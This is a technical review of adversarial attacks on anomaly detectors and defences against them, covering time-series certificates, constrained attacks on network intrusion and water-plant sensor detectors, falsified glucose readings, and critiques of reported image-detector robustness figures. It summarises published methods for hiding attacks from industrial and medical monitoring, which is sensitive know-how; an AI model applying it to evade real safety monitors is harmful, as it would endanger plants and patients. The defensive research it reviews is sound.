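Euclidean distance is a poor measure of change for time series. If a sensor records 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and an attacker delays the spike to get 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, the Euclidean distance between the two series is 1.41, although their shape is the same. Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches each point with nearby points in the other series before measuring the differences, and gives these two series a distance of 0. A limit on DTW distance therefore allows an attacker to make small shifts that don't count towards the limit. Liu and colleagues use median smoothing, rather than adversarial training, to obtain a guarantee against attacks limited in this way.

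Smoothing protects against changes up to some total length $r$. Liu and colleagues convert this into a limit on DTW distance by drawing an envelope around the original series, from the lowest to the highest value within a few time steps of each point. The amount by which an altered series leaves the envelope is a lower bound on its DTW distance from the original. Let $R$ be the total length of the largest change that fits inside the envelope. If $r \le R$, an attacker could make a change of length $r$ without leaving the envelope, so the method gives no DTW certificate.

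For the series with one spike, an envelope of one step either way gives $R = \sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. With $\sigma = 0.5$, 1,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, smoothing can certify a total length of at most about 1.23, which is less than $R$, so even this simple signal gets no certificate.

When $r > R$, the published certificate is

$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M$$

where $M$ is the largest change that fits inside the envelope at a single time step. This appears to be too large. The proof assumes that the attacker's cheapest option is to leave the envelope at one time step, but spreading the excess over all of them costs less and gives only $e = r - R$. For a series of 50 steps with room for a change of 0.1 at each, $R$ is 0.71. If $r = 0.8$, the published formula certifies 0.29, while the argument supports 0.09.

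Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight datasets, including spacecraft telemetry and server measurements. The mean certified DTW distance ranged from 0.011 to 0.351, and the share of inputs with any certificate ranged from 11% to almost 100%. The formula probably inflates these figures. Some reported maxima, up to 2.35, also exceed 1.23, the highest value the stated settings allow.

A detector can be certified on a large share of inputs without being useful. On credit card transactions, one detector had a certificate for 99.9% of inputs, but smoothing had cut its AUROC from 90.0% to 30.0%. Elsewhere, smoothing had varied effects on detection and sometimes improved it.

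The researchers also ran DTW attacks with a budget of 1.0, more than five times the mean certified distance in each case. They measured F1, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Ordinary smoothing, attacked | DTW defence, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL (Mars rover) | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
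| SMD (servers) | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The DTW defence does best throughout, but the certificate cannot explain this because it measures the detector's robustness without changing its decisions. The gain more likely comes from the median and from a denoising step before scoring. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge of the detector but do not say whether their attacks targeted the smoothed version. A correct certificate would cover such an attacker, but only within the certificate's much smaller budget. The method needs no class labels or retraining, but it runs the detector 1,000 times for every window of 50 time steps.

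## Network traffic, sensor readings and patient data

With images, an attack budget limits how much each pixel may change, and any result within the budget is still an image. Most other data follow stricter rules. A network connection record, for example, has fields for protocol, service, duration and byte counts. The protocol field can't move 3% of the way from TCP to UDP, and changing it completely may leave the record with a service that UDP doesn't carry.

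### What an attacker can change

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often standard attacks produce invalid network records. They ran seven attacks on a classifier of network connections and checked the altered records. A valid record had to name exactly one protocol, hold only 0 or 1 in its yes-or-no fields, and pair the protocol with a suitable service, such as SSH with TCP. Up to 80.3% of the altered records were invalid, depending on the attack. PGD and the fast gradient sign method are poorly suited to this data because they change every field at once.

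Real traffic also has to obey rules that this check leaves out. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) gives timing as an example, since a computer can't acknowledge a packet before the packet arrives.

The readings in an industrial plant are physically related. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) worked with SWaT, a small water treatment plant built for research, in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*. One of the plant's 23 safety rules requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the water in the first tank falls to 500 millimetres. When they added 10% gradient-based noise to the sensor and valve data, the detector's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 28.8%. A checker that applied the safety rules caught 88% of these attacks, raising accuracy to 86.1%.

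The researchers then searched for valve and pump settings that would satisfy the rules, and accuracy fell again, to 39.6%. So throwing out invalid examples after an attack, as Grini and colleagues do, overstates how robust a detector is, because a competent attacker searches among the valid ones from the start.

An attacker may also control only some of the sensors. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) limits both the number of altered sensors and the change to each:

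$$\|\delta\|_0 \le B, \qquad |\delta_s| \le \eta_s \;\text{ for every sensor } s$$

The first expression counts the sensors the attacker alters. With $B = 2$, the attacker could falsify a flow reading and a pressure reading, but the tank level reading would still be correct.

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tried to hide an attack by replaying old normal readings. This failed unless they controlled at least 95% of the channels, because the replayed readings no longer agreed with those from the untouched sensors. Another method, which accounted for the relationships between sensors, needed far fewer channels. By altering 4 of 82 sensors in a water distribution network, it cut the detector's recall (the share of anomalies it catches) from 0.68 to 0.12.

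The size of a change is also hard to measure in time series, so Liu and colleagues based their certificate on time warping.

### ARTA: learning which moments to disturb

Hojjati and Armanfard (2026), in *ARTA*, replace PGD with a second network that learns where a detector is fragile. The detector is an autoencoder that reads a stretch of sensor data step by step. The second network, the generator, reads the same data and produces a mask $M$, with one number between 0 and 1 for each time step. The mask blends the readings $X$ with each sensor's own average, $B$:

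$$\tilde X = X \odot M + (1 - M) \odot B$$

Suppose a sensor reads 2, 4, 9, 4 and 1, so its average is 4. A mask of 1 leaves a reading unchanged. A mask of 0.2 at the third step turns the 9 into 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

The two networks take turns to reduce their own losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -A(\tilde X) + \lambda \|M\|_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_D = A(X) + \gamma A(\tilde X)$$

The generator learns masks that maximize the anomaly score $A$, while the detector learns to give low scores to both the original and the disturbed data. The term with $\lambda$ is meant to keep the disturbance short. As printed, it favors long disturbances, because a mask of 0 at every step replaces all the data and incurs no penalty. Hojjati and Armanfard's description fits a penalty on $1 - M$, so the code presumably uses that.

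ARTA trains both of its networks on normal data, so it needs no labelled anomalies. But like other adversarial training on normal data alone, it trains the detector only against attacks that make normal data look anomalous, not against those that disguise anomalies as normal.

The generator can only pull readings towards their average, and it has to treat all the sensors alike at each moment. So it can imitate a brief loss of signal across the whole plant, but not a spike or the failure of a single sensor, although Hojjati and Armanfard want to cover spikes too.

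The tests of ARTA used ten datasets from TSB-AD, a benchmark designed to avoid the faulty labels and lenient scoring of earlier ones. The datasets include heartbeat recordings, server measurements and water quality readings. Detection was scored with VUS-PR, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies that are detected) over all thresholds and several tolerances for the timing of an alarm. Scores run from 0 to 1, and low scores are common because anomalies are rare.

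In a comparison with 26 other results, ARTA came first on seven datasets and second on the other three. On two of the seven, it tied with principal component analysis, a far simpler method. FOLD, a recent detector that treats an anomaly as a build-up of stress in a system, averaged 0.395, close to ARTA's 0.403, because of its huge lead on OPP, a dataset of human movements.

The next table shows what happens without parts of ARTA's training.

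| Version | Average of ten datasets | SVDB (heartbeats) | GECCO (water quality) | PSM (servers) | OPP (movements) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTA | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| No sparsity penalty | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Masks that don't adapt to the detector | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| No generator | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The adversarial game clearly helps ordinary detection on most datasets, but hardly at all on PSM, where masks without the sparsity penalty perform worse than no masks. Results also depend on the weight $\gamma$. The average score peaks at 0.40 with $\gamma = 0.1$ and drops to 0.23 when $\gamma$ is close to zero and to 0.27 when it is very large. Hojjati and Armanfard attribute the gains to the detector's reliance on patterns spread over time instead of a few sensitive moments.

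The evidence for robustness is much weaker. Tests on three datasets replaced between 1% and 20% of the test values with extreme ones, or added noise that drifted over time. ARTA's detection scores fell more slowly than those of three other detectors. That matters to an engineer with unreliable sensors, but it doesn't show that ARTA can withstand an attacker, because the noise was random. None of the tests used the detector's gradient to raise or lower its anomaly score.

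A theorem in the paper doesn't fill the gap. If the score is Lipschitz with constant $L$ and an attacker changes each reading by at most $\epsilon$, the score of the masked data changes by at most $L\epsilon\|M\|_1$. A mask with few large values therefore gives a tight bound. But the finished detector doesn't use the mask, which is the same as setting $M$ to 1 at every step, so the bound grows with the length of the series no matter how sparse the mask was.

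### Evading an autoencoder that watches network traffic

Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, directly study attacks that hide malicious traffic from one-class detectors. They build on PANDA, an attack that turns traffic into images. Each packet becomes a row of 235 bits, which hold its addresses, ports, length and the time since the previous packet. A stack of 235 packets makes a square image, which can be converted back into packets.

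The attacker knows the detector's type and which fields it reads, but not its weights. The attacker therefore trains a substitute autoencoder on harmless traffic and attacks that. The attack may change only the 32 timing bits, so a port scan still scans the same ports. The traffic comes from household devices such as cameras and smart speakers.

The attack clearly shifts the reconstruction error while the altered data is in the computer's memory, but the error returns almost to its original value once Bunzel and Siwakoti save the data as packets and read it back. The conversion undoes much of the attack because packet times have to be whole microseconds and can't go backwards. The step size makes this worse. Adding or subtracting 0.5 and clipping the result to between 0 and 1 either leaves a bit unchanged or turns it into 0.5, which a packet can't store.

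It isn't clear that the attack hides malicious traffic. To pass as harmless, the traffic needs a low reconstruction error, but the formula as printed steps towards a higher one, and the chosen step size is the one that raises the error most. The study gives no overall evasion rate to show whether the attack works.

As a defence, Bunzel and Siwakoti add two detectors instead of retraining the first. One raises an alarm when more than 16% of the reconstruction error falls in the timing columns, where an even spread would put about 14% (32/235). The other is a small autoencoder trained only on the timing bits of clean traffic.

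| Added detector | Input | Altered windows caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of error in the timing columns | Data in memory | 38,947 of 39,058 (99.7%) | 2 of 39,058 |
| Autoencoder for timing bits | Saved packets | 1,323 of 1,342 (98.6%) | 1 of 1,342 |

These rates are close to perfect, though the first detector caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service scans on one smart light bulb. They are also weak evidence of how the detectors would perform against a more capable attacker. The first detector's input includes the half-bits, which a real network could never deliver. The second receives packets whose changes mostly no longer hide the attack, so it may be detecting leftover timing changes that don't help the attacker. Both look only at timing because PANDA changes only timing, and the attacker doesn't know they exist. Bunzel and Siwakoti accept that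 someone who altered other fields, or optimised against the new detectors, might get past them.

RePO, from *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020), depends less on guessing which field the attacker will choose. It hides parts of the input and trains an autoencoder on harmless traffic to fill them in. The autoencoder fills in malicious traffic badly, which widens the gap between the scores for harmless and malicious traffic, so an attacker has to shift the score further to avoid detection. Like PrincipaLS, RePO makes anomalies harder to reconstruct without training on any.

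### ROAST: simulated attacks on selected patients

In patient monitoring, the anomaly may be the tampering itself. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that forecasts a diabetic's blood glucose and recommends insulin. An attacker who falsifies the glucose readings could cause a dangerous dose, so an anomaly detector screens the readings before the forecasting model receives them.

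Patients differ so much that a detector trained on all of them may accept almost anything. ROAST therefore trains on the patients whose readings an attack distorts least. It first simulates an attack on every patient and records its impact at each moment:

$$R(t) = S \cdot \big(x_{\text{attacked}}(t) - x_{\text{original}}(t)\big)^2$$

The weight $S$ reflects how strongly the altered measurement is associated with the outcome. If an attack raises glucose from 110 to 190, the squared difference is 6,400. Multiplying by the paper's weight of 10.78 gives an impact of about 69,000. In the experiments, the attacker alters only one measurement per dataset, so $S$ multiplies every patient's score by the same number and can't affect which patients are selected.

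A clustering program then divides the patients into two groups by their impact scores over time. ROAST keeps the lower-impact group and adds an equal number of simulated attacks on those patients to their normal readings. Elnawawy and colleagues call this outlier exposure, but unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they don't train the detectors to separate labelled outliers from normal data. They expect selecting these patients to improve recall, and adding the attacks to keep the detectors from becoming so strict that they raise too many false alarms.

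ROAST was tested with three detectors on three datasets, which covered glucose, mortality and sepsis. Compared with training on normal data from all patients, it raised recall by an average of 16.2% against black-box attacks and 3.93% against white-box ones. These are relative gains, so a 16.2% gain would take a recall of 0.50 to 0.58. "White-box" here means the attacker knows the forecasting or diagnostic model. The attacker doesn't try to lower the detector's score in either setting.

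The black-box average depends heavily on one result, a gain of 89.8% for a one-class support vector machine on MIMIC, the mortality dataset. The other eight combinations average about 7%. The attack in that case set pacemaker rates to between 150 and 200 beats per minute, but no genuine rate in the dataset exceeds 130, so a rule that flagged anything above 130 would have caught every attack with no false alarms.

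The white-box average comes mostly from the nearest-neighbour detector, whose recall rose by 9.9%. Its precision fell from 0.60 to 0.39, so most of its alarms were false. The baseline is also handicapped, because Elnawawy and colleagues trained on normal data alone but kept settings for two of the three detectors that suit training data in which half the examples are attacks. With these settings, a detector flags roughly half of its own normal training data.

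Some evidence does support patient selection itself. In a wider test with five detectors and four attacks, recall for the more vulnerable patients rose from 0.65 to 0.71, even though they were left out of training. ROAST also trained on 80% fewer patients.

The method assumes that the defender knows in advance which measurement the attacker will falsify, in which direction and within what range. Elnawawy and colleagues tested part of this assumption by selecting patients with one attack algorithm and measuring recall against another. Average recall was 0.71, compared with 0.73 when the two matched. But this tests only the choice of patients, and all four algorithms produce the same kind of falsification. Under PGD, ROAST's recall was 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 from using all patients with simulated attacks.

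A defence can fail when its designers guess wrong about the attack, as Jia and colleagues found when they trained a network to recognise altered readings from the water treatment plant. After training on sensor noise of 10%, the network was 99% accurate at that level but only 50% accurate, no better than chance, when the noise was 1%. Training on 1% noise worked much better against other attacks. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was 99% accurate on all four types of attack after this training.

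### What makes an artificial anomaly plausible

Designers can create artificial anomalies for sensor data by copying the ways instruments fail. *HydroGEM* (2025), a model that checks river-flow records, trains on frozen values, spikes, slow drift, readings cut off at a limit and clocks that are wrong by up to three hours. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) also shuffles the readings within a short window, so that each value is normal but the order is wrong. These methods imitate accidental faults well but may not resemble sabotage, because someone falsifying a tank level has every reason to avoid an obvious sign such as a frozen value.

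To learn how sensors relate to each other, a detector needs training outliers that break those relationships. *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate* (2026) reports that most anomalies in the usual tests show up in a single channel, so a detector can score well without learning how the channels are related. The paper introduces a stricter test built from nine sine waves that share the same noise. It alters some of the channels, but never all of them, in ways that keep each channel's values within their normal range while breaking the relationship between channels. A replay attack on part of a plant has much the same effect, so these examples are better training for detecting sabotage than examples of a frozen sensor.

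A program can also learn to generate the anomalies. *GenIAS* (Zamanzadeh Darban, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compresses a time series into a code, shifts the code by a learned amount and turns it back into a series. Detectors trained on these generated anomalies beat 17 others on nine benchmarks. The size of the shift is still an assumption about where anomalies begin, much like the radius in DROCC.

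Plausible anomalies are harder to create for network traffic than for photographs, because a simulated intrusion has to obey the protocol and still do damage. If a designer distorted packet fields as freely as COBRA distorts photographs, most of the results would be records that no computer could send. The detector could then learn to recognise broken protocol rules and miss an intrusion that follows them.

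In patient data, even a realistic value may not show whether a reading is normal or anomalous. In the glucose data that Elnawawy and colleagues used, one standard outlier test flags 12% of an average patient's genuine readings, and another flags 3%. A reading of 190 might be an attacker's fabrication or a genuine rise after a meal. Only context, such as recent meals, insulin doses and earlier readings, could distinguish the two, and ROAST's attacker can read that context too.

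## How far the reported robustness can be trusted

Most of the robustness figures for image detectors come from the detectors' own designers, who also chose the attack, the perturbation budget and the baselines. The most direct comparison is on MVTec AD, where five detectors have AUROC figures under two-sided PGD at both of the usual budgets.

| Detector | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
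| PrincipaLS | 24.4% | 10.6% |
| ZARND | 30.1% | 11.0% |
| RODEO | 14.9% | 4.9% |
| COBRA | 75.1% | 34.2% |
| PatchGuard | 80.3% | 71.1% |

COBRA's figures, and those for PrincipaLS and ZARND at 2/255, come from the COBRA paper by Mirzaei and colleagues. RODEO's 14.9% comes from the earlier RODEO paper by Mirzaei and colleagues, and the other figures come from *PatchGuard*.

At 2/255, COBRA and PatchGuard are reasonably comparable, since both papers report 1,000 PGD steps and both detectors were trained against a similar budget. But PatchGuard leads by only five points, and it was probably tested against the weaker attack, because that attack also raised the scores of intact patches in defective images.

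The 8/255 column favours PatchGuard, which trained against that attack budget. COBRA trained against a smaller one, and PrincipaLS and RODEO probably did too. *PatchGuard* reports the same AUROCs on unaltered images for PrincipaLS (63.8%) and RODEO (61.5%) as the older RODEO paper, which tested both at 2/255. Retraining for a larger budget would normally change these scores, as it did for PatchGuard, whose score fell from 90.1% to 88.1%.

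*PatchGuard*'s main table also omits COBRA, although the paper cites it and three researchers worked on both. The best competing method in the table scores 13.7% on MVTec AD under attack, 57 points below PatchGuard. Including COBRA, which scores 34.2%, would have cut the lead to 37 points, and retraining COBRA for 8/255 might have cut it further.

### One group, many reruns

Mohammad Hossein Rohban of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran is an author of the papers on ATD, RODEO, COBRA and PatchGuard. FrameShield and ZARND come from the same research group. PrincipaLS is therefore the only detector in the table above from outside that group, and the group itself ran the PrincipaLS tests reported there.

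There is no sign that the group handicapped PrincipaLS. Its designers, Lo and colleagues, reported 24.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the RODEO paper reports 23.6%. The figures for MVTec AD at 2/255 are closer, at 24.3% and 24.0%, but this may be partly luck because Lo and colleagues shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels.

Other reruns match the original results less closely. The ZARND paper reports an AUROC of 89.0% on unaltered head CT scans, but *PatchGuard* reports only 64.3% for the same method. ZARND doesn't train on the normal data, so the difference must come from the pretrained network, the choice of images or how the researchers prepared them.

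The RODEO paper also probably swaps the results for ALOE and ATOM. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a budget of 8/255, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that ALOE scored 28.7% under attack and ATOM 6.7%, whereas the RODEO paper reports 5.0% for ALOE and 24.4% for ATOM. The scores without an attack are reversed too. In both papers, the two methods do worse than guessing under attack.

### What moves the numbers

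The budget has the largest effect, as the table shows. Image size also matters, because the same budget per pixel allows a total change (in L2 norm) seven times as large in a 224×224 image as in a 32×32 one.

A large number of attack steps is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. In the tests of ATD and RODEO, the size of each step is 2.5 times the budget divided by the number of steps. With a budget of 2/255, a thousand steps of 0.005 brightness levels can move a pixel by five levels in total, and so can ten steps of half a level, but the projection limits both to two levels. The longer attack follows the gradient more closely but cannot change a pixel any further. On CIFAR-10, PrincipaLS lost only one point when the attack went from five steps to 1,000.

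Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked ATD with 100 steps and its rivals with ten, which if anything favoured the rivals. The number of steps used in the COBRA paper is unclear, because the main tables report 1,000 but the tables for individual classes give the same averages for 100.

Attacking the classifier beneath a detector is a weaker test of the detector than attacking the detector's score. OSAD looked robust in its original tests because they attacked the classifier, and ATD shows the same effect. When the attacker altered only normal images, ATD's detection AUROC was 91.8% under an attack on the classifier but 83.7% under an attack on the detector. Classification accuracy showed the opposite pattern, at 84.7% under the attack on the detector and 62.2% under the attack on the classifier.

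### With a fixed threshold

Many real attackers would have no reason to attack both normal and anomalous inputs. For example, someone who wants to get faulty parts past a camera doesn't need to alter the good ones.

Suppose normal scores are Gaussian with mean 0, anomaly scores are Gaussian with mean 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The operator sets the threshold at 1.645, which gives 5% false alarms. An attacker can then shift any score by 2.

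| Attack | AUROC | False alarms | Anomalies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 5% | 99% |
| Hiding only | 92.1% | 5% | 64% |
| Both sides | 50.0% | 64% | 64% |

The two-sided AUROC is no better than guessing. But against an attacker who only hides anomalies, the detector still catches 64% of them at a 5% false alarm rate, where guessing would catch 5%.

The AUROC under hiding attacks alone has the opposite fault of understating the damage. It is still 92.1% even though more than a third of the anomalies get through, compared with 1% before the attack. The score stays high because AUROC also covers lower thresholds, which would still catch most of the disguised anomalies, but an operator who doesn't know about the attack has no reason to lower the threshold.

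Mirzaei and colleagues also measured COBRA's false-alarm rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalies. A two-sided attack raises this rate from 18.5% to 36.8% on MVTec AD and from 24.9% to 54.7% on ImageNet. However, the researchers choose the threshold again after the attack, and an operator would have to know what attacked anomalies look like to do the same.

Some of the figures they give for ZARND in the same comparison are impossible. On ImageNet under attack, ZARND reportedly catches 95% of anomalies with 64.8% false alarms, so 95% of anomalies score above the threshold and 35.2% of normal inputs score below it. Across all pairs of an anomaly and a normal input, the anomaly must therefore score higher in at least 0.95 × 0.352, or 33.4%, of them. The AUROC measures this share, so it can't be below 33.4%, but the reported value is 27.4%. The figures for ZARND on CityScapes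 street scenes and on skin lesions are impossible for the same reason. COBRA's own figures don't have this problem, but they deserve some caution too.

### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

A detector can look robust because its gradient is masked or obfuscated, meaning that it misleads the attacker. This may have happened with AROS.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) recounts how researchers have broken many published defences with better attacks. Carlini and colleagues drew up a checklist in 2019 to catch such failures earlier. According to the summary in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it calls for several different attacks, proof that each has converged, and adaptive attacks designed around the particular defence. AutoAttack automates part of this by combining two versions of PGD that adjust their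 own step size, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradient.

A simple check is to try attacks that don't use the detector's gradient. They should do less damage than PGD, and if they do more, PGD is failing. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked seven other detectors and tested ATD on the altered images. The most damaging attack left ATD's two-sided AUROC at 86.5%, well above the 69.3% under direct PGD, so ATD passed. COBRA also passed, because a black-box attack did less damage than PGD on all six datasets tested. *PatchGuard* lists a black-box attack among its tests but gives no results for it.

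COBRA also fails the check that an attack should never raise the AUROC. Besides the rises for carpets and the digit 1, its AUROC goes up under attack from 80.8% to 85.8% when CIFAR-10 is normal and the anomalies are handwritten digits. On MNIST, the average over all digits goes up by 3.6 points. Chance doesn't explain that rise, because the standard deviation across five training runs was below one point both with and without the attack.

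AutoAttack results are weaker evidence of robustness for detectors than for classifiers, because researchers have to adapt the attack to detectors and the adaptation may weaken it. In the COBRA tests on Fashion-MNIST, PGD lowered Deep SVDD to 7.9%, but AutoAttack, which is supposed to be stronger, left it at 48.1%. The COBRA paper also gives two different figures for an adaptive version of AutoAttack on ImageNet, 61.8% and 54.7%.

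The next table summarises the evidence for seven detectors.

| Detector | Checks beyond ordinary PGD | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| ATD | Transferred attacks and AutoAttack did no more than slight extra damage | No attack designed around its features |
| RODEO | AutoAttack and its adaptive version changed the average by about a point at most | Weak on MVTec AD even under PGD |
| COBRA | Black-box attack did less damage than PGD | Scores that rise under attack |
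| PatchGuard | AutoAttack and segmentation attacks did little extra damage | No figures for an attack on the image score alone |
| AdvRAD | Averaging the gradient over noise cost about 7 points on VisA | Main result on MVTec AD uses ordinary PGD |
| AROS | AutoAttack did little extra damage | High score without adversarial training |
| ROSS | Adaptive attack tried | It did less damage than the ordinary attack |

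The robustness results for ATD and RODEO are the most trustworthy. Both use ordinary networks to compute a score from pixels, so a PGD attack on the score already passes through the whole defence, leaving less for an adaptive attack to exploit. AdvRAD also withstood an adaptive attack, though with a lower score. The evidence for AROS and ROSS doesn't rule out masked gradients.

Valid certificates avoid the problem, but those from OCSDF and median smoothing cover much smaller changes than the attacks in these tests.

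### Unfamiliar changes

COBRA and PatchGuard were trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Their designers also tested them against attacks that limit the total length of the change, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels a lot. With this limit set to 128/255, COBRA's AUROC on MVTec AD was 79.6% and PatchGuard's was 77.2%.

The test's budget is small for large photographs, so the result is weaker evidence of robustness to an unfamiliar attack than it seems. In a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, changing every value by 2/255 produces a change about six times as long as the test allows. Changing every value by 8/255, PatchGuard's training budget, produces one about 24 times as long.

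CIFAR-10 is a harder test because its images are small. On these images, a perturbation of length 128/255 is more than half as long as the longest one allowed by COBRA's usual budget of 4/255. COBRA's AUROC fell to 48.9%, compared with 62.3% under the kind of attack it had trained against. This suggests that its robustness carries over only partly to a different kind of attack.

Neither paper tests robustness to a sticker, a change of lighting or a smear on the camera lens. Someone in a factory could introduce any of these far more easily than a precise change to every pixel.

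### Reruns by other researchers

For classifiers, there are now tools for checking robustness tests. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets can create a false sense of security. Their benchmark, AttackBench, runs gradient-based attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* puts deliberately mislabelled examples, called canaries, into the training data and uses them to probe the worst case. The canaries exposed weaknesses that standard tests had missed in both adversarially trained and certified models.

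Independent reruns of robust anomaly detectors are scarce, but Khan and Krawczyk provide one for PatchGuard. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, they report an AUROC of 68.3% on MVTec AD, close to the published 71.1%. Their figure of 92.7% for unaltered images may come from the wrong column, because the published figures are 88.1% for detection and 92.7% for localization. Their figures for COBRA are identical to the published ones and add little.

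Khan and Krawczyk's own defence shows how much an adaptive attack can change a comparison. It protects a memory-bank detector that has only four normal reference images per category. The defence scores several copies of each test image and takes the median distance for each patch. Each copy is shifted by a few pixels so that the attack no longer lines up with the patch grid. The defence also corrects the features with a small network trained on attacked and noisy versions of the reference images.

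This defence scores 76.2% on MVTec AD under a standard attack, ahead of PatchGuard's 68.3%. An attack adapted to the defence lowers this to 67.1%, slightly below PatchGuard's score. Even 67.1% may be too high, because the attack's loss function raises the scores of intact patches in a defective image while it lowers those of the defect. The loss function in PatchGuard's tests does the same.
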